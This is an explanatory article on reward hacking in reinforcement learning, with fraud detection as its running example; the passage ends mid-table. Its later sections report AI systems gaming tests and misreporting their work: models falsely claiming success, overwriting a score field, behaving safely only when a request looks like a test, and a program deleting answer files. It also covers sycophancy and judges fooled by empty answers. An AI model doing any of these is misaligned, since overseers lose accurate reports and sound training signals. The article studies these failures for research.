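# Gaming of learned reward models in reinforcement learning, with fraud detection as a case

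## Rewards, their stand-ins and the terms of fraud detection

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more of it. Suppose a bank trains a system this way to screen card transactions, with a reward of one point for every fraudulent transaction it flags and no penalty for flagging a legitimate one. The trained system flags every transaction, because a flag can earn a point but never lose one. It catches all the fraud and gets the highest possible score, but if a flag holds up the payment, no customer can buy anything. Researchers call this kind of result reward hacking.

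### Policies, rewards and how training uses them

An agent is the system that acts. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first the heater goes on and off at random. After many trials, without anyone having programmed the rule, the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

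Training does not aim at the reward of a single moment but at the expected return, the average total that a policy $\pi$ collects:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average is over the randomness in the policy's choices and in the environment. When decisions don't affect each other, as when a system judges unrelated transactions one at a time, the sum has a single term and the expected return is the average reward per decision.

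A common family of training methods, policy gradients, raises the expected return by small steps in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The training program runs the current policy and records its actions and the return $R$ that followed. For each action, the program computes the change to the network's parameters $\theta$ that would make that action more likely, then applies that change in proportion to the return.

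A toy fraud policy with one adjustable number $\theta$ flags any transaction with probability $\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so at $\theta=0$ it flags half of them. If it flags a fraud, it earns one point. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5, so a step size of 0.1 raises $\theta$ by 0.05 and the probability of flagging from 50% to about 51.2%. False alarms and transactions that the policy passes earn zero and leave $\theta$ unchanged, so only caught fraud changes the policy, and always towards more flagging. Engineers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of recent attempts, so that actions with below-average rewards become less likely. Lambert explains that a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the updates less variable without changing their average direction. With or without a baseline, the update does not take into account why an action earned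 its reward.

### True objectives and proxy rewards

The bank's true objective is to lose little money to fraud without turning away honest customers or overloading its investigators with false alarms. The bank would struggle to write this objective down in full, let alone measure it after every transaction. The count of caught frauds is a proxy reward, a score that training maximises in place of the true objective. Such proxies are common in machine learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence at a task, and passed unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) for working code.

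Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as $r^{\star}$ and the proxy as $\tilde r$, and call the reward misspecified whenever $\tilde r$ does not preserve the preference order of $r^{\star}$. A proxy that gave every outcome half its true value would do no harm, because it would rank the outcomes in the same order.

Someone can write the proxy by hand, as with the thermostat or the one-point fraud reward. This works where the goal is easy to state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is not. A person can tell at a glance whether a robot has done either one well, but has no obvious way to express that judgement as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Having a person score everything the robot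 does would be impractical, since training may take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as the reward.

Human judgements are one of several sources of reward. Wang and colleagues also describe rewards from AI judges, which pass on the judge's blind spots and biases, and from automatic checkers such as unit tests, which are objective but narrow because they score only the final answer, not how the system reached it. A reward model can also learn from past outcomes. Lambert describes outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, which learn from solutions labelled right or wrong to estimate the probability that a new solution is right. A fraud model trained on past transactions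 labelled fraudulent or legitimate is much the same kind of model. It becomes a reward model once a developer uses its score to reward another system.

### Fitting a reward model to human choices

People find it hard to give consistent marks out of ten and easier to say which of two things they prefer. The usual reward model for language systems therefore learns from pairs. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two answers and picks one, and the model must find scores that explain the picks. The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

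$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

If the model scores one answer 2 and the other 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will choose the higher-scored answer. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same chance, since only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

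Training adjusts the scores to minimise the loss $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the answer scored 2, and 1.31 if they chose the other one. Training also adjusts the scores nearly three times as strongly after the unexpected choice. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at values that predict people's choices as well as the model can.

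A reward model's score predicts what a person would pick, but people do not pick consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of these choices. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the choices about sentiment and 46% of those about summaries, where random guessing would give 25%. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their model a 10% chance that the human answered at random, which allows for slips but not for mistakes that most labellers share.

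### Training against the reward model

Once the reward model exists, a policy-gradient method can train the language system to produce answers that score well. A policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and so developers typically add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the system as it was before this stage:

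$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second quantity is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows large when the new policy often gives answers that the old one would almost never have given. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old policy.

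Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty on a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and gave several reasons for it. It keeps some variety in the output. It also helped define their style tasks, because the human judges rated only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The most important reason here is that their reward model had learned from the original system's texts, and its scores were reliable only for similar texts.

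Lambert derives the exact solution to the objective. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the reference policy chooses evenly between the earlier answers that scored 2 and 1, the best policy gives the higher-scored answer 73% of the time with $\beta=1$ and more than 99.99% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. Little is lost with either $\beta$ if the reward model ranks the two answers correctly, but if it ranks them wrongly, the weaker penalty at $\beta=0.1$ turns a modest error into near-certain bad behaviour. Optimisation pressure is this push towards higher-scored answers, and a smaller $\beta$ allows more of it.

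According to Lambert, most training on human preferences still included a KL penalty in 2026. But many developers have switched it off in the newer training of reasoning systems, where automatic checkers supply the reward.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. It is also called specification gaming or reward gaming, and some writers treat "reward overoptimisation" as a synonym. It occurs outside toy examples too. Rogero reports a June 2026 audit in which the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. Cursor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

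*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies such that moving from one to the other raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. The fraud reward meets this definition easily, because a policy that flags everything catches more fraud than a selective one but does worse on everything else the bank cares about. The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exist, not that training ever moves from the better one to the worse.

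The general idea is older than machine learning. The economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a remark that Lambert quotes, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once people use it to control what happens. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a bank may find that its best fraud analysts catch the most fraud. If it then pays analysts for each fraud they catch, the count will rise and become a less reliable measure of who is good at the job.

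Many training failures are not reward hacking. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses the name "reward-result gap" for cases where the reward is correct but the agent still behaves badly, for example because rewards are too rare to learn from or because the agent explored too little. An agent that is hacking its reward gets a high proxy score, unlike one that has failed to learn, so the score helps to tell them apart. Reward hacking also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A fraud system that collects points by flagging everything will keep collecting them on new transactions.

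An agent can also interfere with the process that produces the reward, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call reward tampering. It might change the program that computes the reward, the feedback that trains the reward model, or the information that reaches that model. A fraud system that gained access to the bank's records and relabelled honest transactions as confirmed fraud would be tampering. One that flags every transaction because the existing rules reward it is gaming the reward without tampering. Better reward design can in principle cure gaming, while tampering also calls for secure software and protected data. The distinction is not sharp, and Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, since a complete enough reward function could in principle penalise it like any other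 bad behaviour.

### The four outcomes of a fraud decision

A fraud system that must either flag a transaction or pass it can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Three ratios summarise the results:

- Recall is the share of all fraud that the system flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraud.
- The base rate is the share of all transactions that are fraud, whatever the system does.

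The table gives these for an invented batch of 100,000 transactions, 100 of them fraudulent. The selective policy flags 500 transactions, and the other policy flags all 100,000.

| | Selective policy | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|
| Caught fraud (true positive) | 80 | 100 |
| False alarm (false positive) | 420 | 99,900 |
| Missed fraud (false negative) | 20 | 0 |
| Legitimate and passed (true negative) | 99,480 | 0 |
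| Recall | 80% | 100% |
| Precision | 16% | 0.1% |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even the selective policy is wrong in about five of every six flags. That is normal when fraud is rare, because even a small error rate among 99,900 legitimate transactions produces more mistaken flags than there are frauds. Flagging everything lowers precision to the base rate, the same as flagging at random would. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when fraud is this rare, because a system that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

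The reward of one point per caught fraud depends only on the first row of the table. The selective policy earns 80 points and the policy that flags everything earns 100, even though it raises 99,480 more false alarms.

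## Classic cases of agents that scored well and failed the task

Researchers ran into reward hacking in simulators and video games well before they trained language models on human feedback. These older cases are useful because they are small enough that the reward fits in a sentence and a little arithmetic shows why the wrong behaviour scored highest. Some rewards left out a penalty, some were given for an intermediate step instead of the goal, and some relied on a measurement that the agent could satisfy without doing the task.

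### A missing penalty: the bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the reward for balancing alone as zero at every step and minus one if the bicycle falls. The agent observes the angle of the handlebars, the tilt of the bicycle and how fast both are changing, then chooses how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. To succeed it must stay upright for 1,000 seconds, in which time it covers 2.8 kilometres.

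This reward takes no account of direction, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away from it. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

A bicycle riding in a circle spends half of each lap getting closer to a distant goal and half getting farther away. Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre gained, loses none for moving away, and rides a circle with a radius of 30 metres. Each lap brings it 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres back, so it scores 60 points. A straight ride to a goal one kilometre away earns 1,000 points and then ends. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the circling agent passes that total on its 17th lap. The straight ride earns more points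 per metre, and circling wins only because it can go on forever. A bicycle is also very stable on a circle of the right size, so the circling agent rarely incurs the penalty for falling.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. The agent loses one point for each step along the row and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of three points for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns two points and a step back loses one, so going forward and back earns one point. An agent that goes straight from the far end to the goal collects 106 points. One that first goes back and forth 50 times collects 156, and each further round trip would add another point.

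Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the following bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's row the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of three, but a step back now loses three, so the bonuses on a round trip cancel and the agent loses two points, as it did before the designer added any bonuses. With no discounting, the bonuses along any path add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, which is zero when the path ends where it began. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this kind never change which policies are best. They also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows more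 about the environment.

A reward of one point per caught fraud omits losses, as the bicycle reward did. The bicycle's true progress was the metres it gained towards the goal minus the metres it lost, but the reward counted only the metres gained. A fraud system's value is roughly the fraud it catches minus the cost of its false alarms, but the reward counts only the fraud caught. An agent can therefore score well on the bicycle task by repeatedly riding towards the goal and away from it, and on the fraud task by catching a lot of fraud while raising many false alarms.

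The bicycle agent's reward function is easier to repair, however, because the penalty for losing a metre should obviously equal the reward for gaining one. A bank has to decide how many false alarms outweigh one caught fraud, and the theorem about potentials does not supply that number. The bicycle agent also had to repeat a loop to gain reward from the missing penalty, whereas a fraud system can gain from such an omission on every transaction.

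### An intermediate score in place of the goal: the boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) explains that OpenAI assumed the score would reflect success in the race, and so included the game in an internal test of learning methods.

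The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, timed to knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. A developer who saw only the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do.

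The explanation is much the same as for the bicycle. The three targets in the lagoon never run out, while a race offers a limited number before it ends. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a badly designed shaping reward (extra reward given on the way to a goal).

Even a small reward of this kind can do damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with a three-state example. In the first state, the agent waits, usually for a long time, and earns nothing. In the second, which leads toward the goal, it loses one point per step. The third is the goal, where the agent receives a large reward and returns to the first state.

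Suppose reaching the goal earns 20 points, each step on the stepping stone loses 1, and a full cycle takes 100 steps on average, nearly all of them spent waiting. An agent that always continues to the goal earns 19 points per cycle, or 0.19 per step. If the designer scores the stepping stone at plus one to encourage the agent, continuing to the goal earns 0.21 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The best-scoring policy is therefore to stay there permanently, which has a true reward of minus one per step, the worst possible result.

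Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little of the value of a means into the reward leads to this outcome if the reward for the goal is large enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only their example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can easily return to a useful intermediate state. CoastRunners roughly fits that description, since a boat can finish a race only once.

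Developers still make this mistake. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that developers were training to fix software bugs. At first they rewarded only a successful fix, which the model could not achieve. All its attempts at a problem scored zero, and the training method relied on differences in score between attempts, so the model learned nothing. The developers then gave partial credit for editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes. Scores now differed, so the model could learn from them, but it made more edits and ran more tests without fixing anything. The partial credit did not break a working system, since the model could not fix the bugs before either, but it made the model look active when it was learning nothing useful.

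### A faulty measurement: the empty list and the impossible landing

GenProg repairs faulty programs using a method modelled on evolution rather than reinforcement learning. It makes many altered copies of a faulty program, runs each one on a set of tests, and produces more variations of the copies that pass the most. The number of tests passed serves as the reward.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. A proper test would also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input. The flaw could equally be described as a missing penalty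 for losing numbers, so this case is not clearly distinct from the bicycle case.

In another GenProg experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate program deleted the files, which left the tests with nothing to compare, so they gave every program a perfect score. Deleting the files was reward tampering, whereas the empty list had left the tests intact. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

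Closing these loopholes eventually led GenProg to working repairs, but closing one loophole can also open another. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. Krcah first scored the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better, still without jumping. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole up into the air.

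Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that had to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block over instead of stacking it. Human judges can also be fooled. In one case, a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object.

Sometimes the score is reasonable but the simulation is flawed. Krakovna's collection of such cases, which held about 60 examples in 2020, includes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem was a mistaken assumption about the simulator's physics rather than the bug itself, and that designers of real-world systems also make such assumptions, often without noticing.

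In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary method to design control software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected slow progress, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. Because of this error, the simulator recorded no force and no stress, although a real landing with that force would have been a disaster.

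### Language models in training games with planted loopholes

A team led by Pin-Yu Chen, from IBM Research and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, looked for the same behaviour in language models. They built four training games, planted a loophole in each, and trained a range of models on them with standard reinforcement learning. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that the models learned to use the loopholes in almost every case, though nobody had told them to cheat. The team presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.

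One game did not adequately penalize false reports. Models answered questions and then reported whether their answers were correct, and the researchers audited some of the reports. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to claim success regardless of their answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a false claim of success earns one point if it isn't audited and loses four if it is. Lying then has a positive expected score whenever fewer than one in five claims is audited.

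In a second game, models wrote summaries and earned reward for overlap in words and short phrases, which was used as a proxy for conveying the meaning. The more capable models produced summaries that scored well but were less useful or coherent. In a third game, models had to write computer code inside a structured file that also contained a field for the score. They changed the score instead of solving the problem.

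The remaining game mixed harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. Models learned to rely on the style, behaving safely when a request looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like ordinary use. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar, older case from Charles Ofria's work on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

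The way policy gradients work explains how the models learned to cheat. In the self-grading and style games, a model found the exploit by chance, was rewarded, and then used it more often. In the summary game, copying words earned reward from the start. IBM Research also reports that learning one exploit helped models discover others, and that a student model trained on the output of a cheating teacher cheated more. Exploits became more common as models became more capable, and they appeared alongside real improvements, which makes them easy to miss.

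IBM Research presents this as broader than ordinary reward hacking, arguing that a model can exploit the training environment even when the reward is correct. That may be true of the game about writing style, but it fits the others poorly, because word overlap, a self-reported grade and an editable score are all ordinary proxies.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured how much reinforcement learning itself contributes to gaming. The training used a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt, with an automatic checker supplying the reward. It raised the share of answers that the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern, although each run sampled only 320 answers. Exploits already made up 56.2% of accepted answers before training and 97.8% afterwards. The checker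 gave exploits and correct answers the same reward, so the reward did not favor correct answers over exploits.

Cheating learned in one setting can appear in another. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to override the program that checked their answers. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, they instead wrote the answers that the visible tests expected into their code. One model, Qwen3-8B, had a hacking rate on HumanEval of 3% after training on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and found that R1-Zero, which was trained more heavily by reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than V3.

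*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and found that most hacked more often as the games got harder. Telling them to obey the rules reduced the hacking but did not end it. Models that kept a memory between games tended to continue hacking once they had started.

### How common the failures are

The classic cases are collected anecdotes, so they are not evidence of how often reward hacking happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for their "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna and colleagues built their list from existing lists and contributions. Neither collection includes a count of the training runs in which nothing went wrong.

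The selection of examples could overstate or understate how common hacking is. People are more likely to send in an amusing failure than an uneventful success, which makes hacking look more common. But Lehman and colleagues also note that researchers tend to treat these results as a nuisance, fix the bug and never publish what happened. Hacks that nobody notices are also missing from the lists.

The newer experiments give rates, but mostly for environments that researchers built to make cheating possible and easy to detect. The 17% for Qwen3-8B, for example, is the rate after training in one such environment. A developer with a different reward and task could see a much higher or lower rate.

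## How a reward model learned from examples is exploited

The flaws in the classic cases were easy to state once someone had noticed them. A learned reward model contains no rule that anyone could read and correct, and its score for any output could be wrong. A policy trained against the model tends to exploit the errors that raise its score.

### How training turns small errors into large ones

A reward model is most accurate on outputs like those in its training data. When reinforcement learning begins, the policy usually produces outputs of that kind, and a higher score usually means a better output. Each update then makes high-scoring outputs more likely, until the policy often produces outputs that were rare or absent in the human comparisons used to train the reward model. According to Wang and colleagues, superficial signs of quality dominate the score on such outputs.

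Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found evidence of this movement in four language models and 15 datasets. They compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning in the internal representation of a reward model they had designed. Reward-hacked responses lay far from the starting policy's responses, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to them.

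The reward model makes larger errors on unfamiliar outputs, overrating some and underrating others. Training makes the policy favor the overrated outputs, so the errors don't cancel. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely before training, but the reward model overrates one by two points and underrates the other by two. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the overrated answer $e^4$, or about 55, times as often as the other. The average error over the two answers is zero, but nearly all the answers the policy now gives are overrated.

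Selection has this effect even without training. In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose every answer has a true quality of 5, and its score is that quality plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Answers generated | Average score of the winner | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5 |
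| 10 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 5 |

If 100 answers are equally good, the highest-scoring one looks 2.5 points better than average only because its error raised its score the most. If the answers differ in quality as much as their errors do, the top answer scores about 3.5 points above average but is about 1.8 points better, so half of the apparent gain is real. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect under its usual name, regressional Goodhart.

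Selecting the highest-scoring answer can lower true quality, not just exaggerate the gain, if the errors are larger among worse answers. For example, we can add 100 unfamiliar answers to the earlier 100, which had a quality of 5. The unfamiliar answers have a quality of only 3, but their errors have a standard deviation of 3. Their best score averages 10.5, against 7.5 for the familiar answers. The highest-scoring answer is now almost always an unfamiliar one, so true quality drops from 5 to 3 while the score rises.

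Real reward models are easier to exploit than the one in this example because their errors tend to be similar for similar answers, rather than drawn at random for each answer. An update that makes one overrated answer more likely therefore also promotes others that share the feature that caused the error.

But not every error matters. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) worked out which errors affect policy-gradient training, using a simplified policy with a single prompt. An answer generally gains probability only if its score is above the policy's current average, so overrating a terrible answer does no harm if its score stays below that average. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The mediocre answer started out more likely than the best one, and the policy stayed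 on it for a long time before finding the best. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on very improbable answers have a negligible effect, because each answer influences the update in proportion to its probability. This guarantee holds only if the wrongly scored answers are rare enough at the start of training, and the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with the length of the run. An error that is harmless in a short run may therefore matter in a long one, so the result is compatible with policies exploiting errors on rare outputs.

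### Features that accompany quality

Detailed answers are often better than brief ones, and they are also longer, so a reward model that gives points for length will predict many human choices correctly. Miao and colleagues cite length as a standard example of a feature that reward models learn in place of what people value. Making an answer longer is much easier for a policy than making it better. Other learned features are less predictable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

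Agreement with the user is another such feature, and it contributed to a public failure in April 2025. On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

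OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

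OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Scores on the standard test sets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI's trials with users measure, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become part of the reward. A model that had learned to please its users would therefore score well on both the reward and the trials.

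### What the raters cannot see

People who rated GPT-4o's answers could read the flattery, but sometimes raters lack the information that would reveal a failure. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human judgements of video clips. The raters saw a simulated robot hand from a single angle and approved of what looked like a grasp, so the policy learned to make the hand appear to grasp an object without actually grasping it.

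More data of the same kind would not have solved this problem. If the raters had compared ten times as many clips from the same angle, the reward model would have become more confident that the hovering hand was a success. It would also have scored well on a test made from more of these clips, because the raters labeling the test would have made the same mistake. A second camera could have helped by showing the gap between the hand and the object.

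Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score, in their example a valid proof and a fabricated argument. A fraud investigator who reads only a system's written reason for each flag has a similar problem, because a persuasive but wrong reason may look like a correct one.

### Inputs unlike the training data

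Developers increasingly use general language models as judges instead of building a separate reward model. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reasoning questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. Training collapsed when the model began writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model moved sharply away from its starting behaviour.

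The researchers then tried ten such strings on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Some, such as a blank space and a single colon, had even less content than "Solution". None contains an answer, so a judge is wrong whenever it accepts one. The table compares these mistakes with each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

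| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty strings accepted, on average | Highest rate for one string on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o and Master-RM-7B agree with people equally well, yet GPT-4o accepts far more empty strings. Ordinary responses nearly always contain an attempt at an answer, so agreement on them is weak evidence of how a judge will treat a response with no answer. The policy in the collapsed run started producing such responses though no one had looked for them.

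Zhao and colleagues trained their own judge, Master-RM-7B, from Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded responses and 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on the 160,000 responses alone, accepted 1.1% of the empty strings, while the original model accepted 12.6%. Adding the 20,000 examples brought the rate close to zero, although none of them contained the strings used in the test. This supports the view that the judges' training data had contained too few examples of this kind.

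Missing examples may be only part of the explanation. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. A capable judge may solve the problem itself, compare its own solution with the reference, and accept the response because those two match. Within the Qwen family, the judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters were easier to fool than those with 7 or 14 billion.

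### Why test accuracy is a weak guide to the trained policy

The usual test of a reward model measures its accuracy, which is the share of comparisons it ranks correctly in a fixed set where one answer is known to be better. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that accuracy counts every misranking equally, although policy training is most sensitive to errors among high-scoring outputs. The test answers also predate policy training, so they may not resemble what the policy later produces. Theoretical work also shows that a reward model with low error on its training data can still lead to a bad policy.

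Wen and colleagues measured the relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the result in an artificial setting. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. Accuracy had a correlation with quality of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.64 under PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Squaring these correlations shows that accuracy accounted for about 57% and 41% of the variation in quality. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. Real reward models may be harder to compare, because these ten differed only in random label errors, whereas models from different developers can also differ systematically, such as by favoring longer responses.

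In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 14 public reward models. They chose mathematics because a correct final answer measures success objectively. Scores on existing benchmarks were only weakly related to how well the optimised systems solved problems. To find out why, they built 16 versions of the test and compared each with the degree of overoptimisation, meaning how far a reward model's scores and the true results diverge as selection gets stronger. The table gives the share of variation explained ($r^2$) for four versions, with two language models as policies.

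| Right and wrong answers in the test | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
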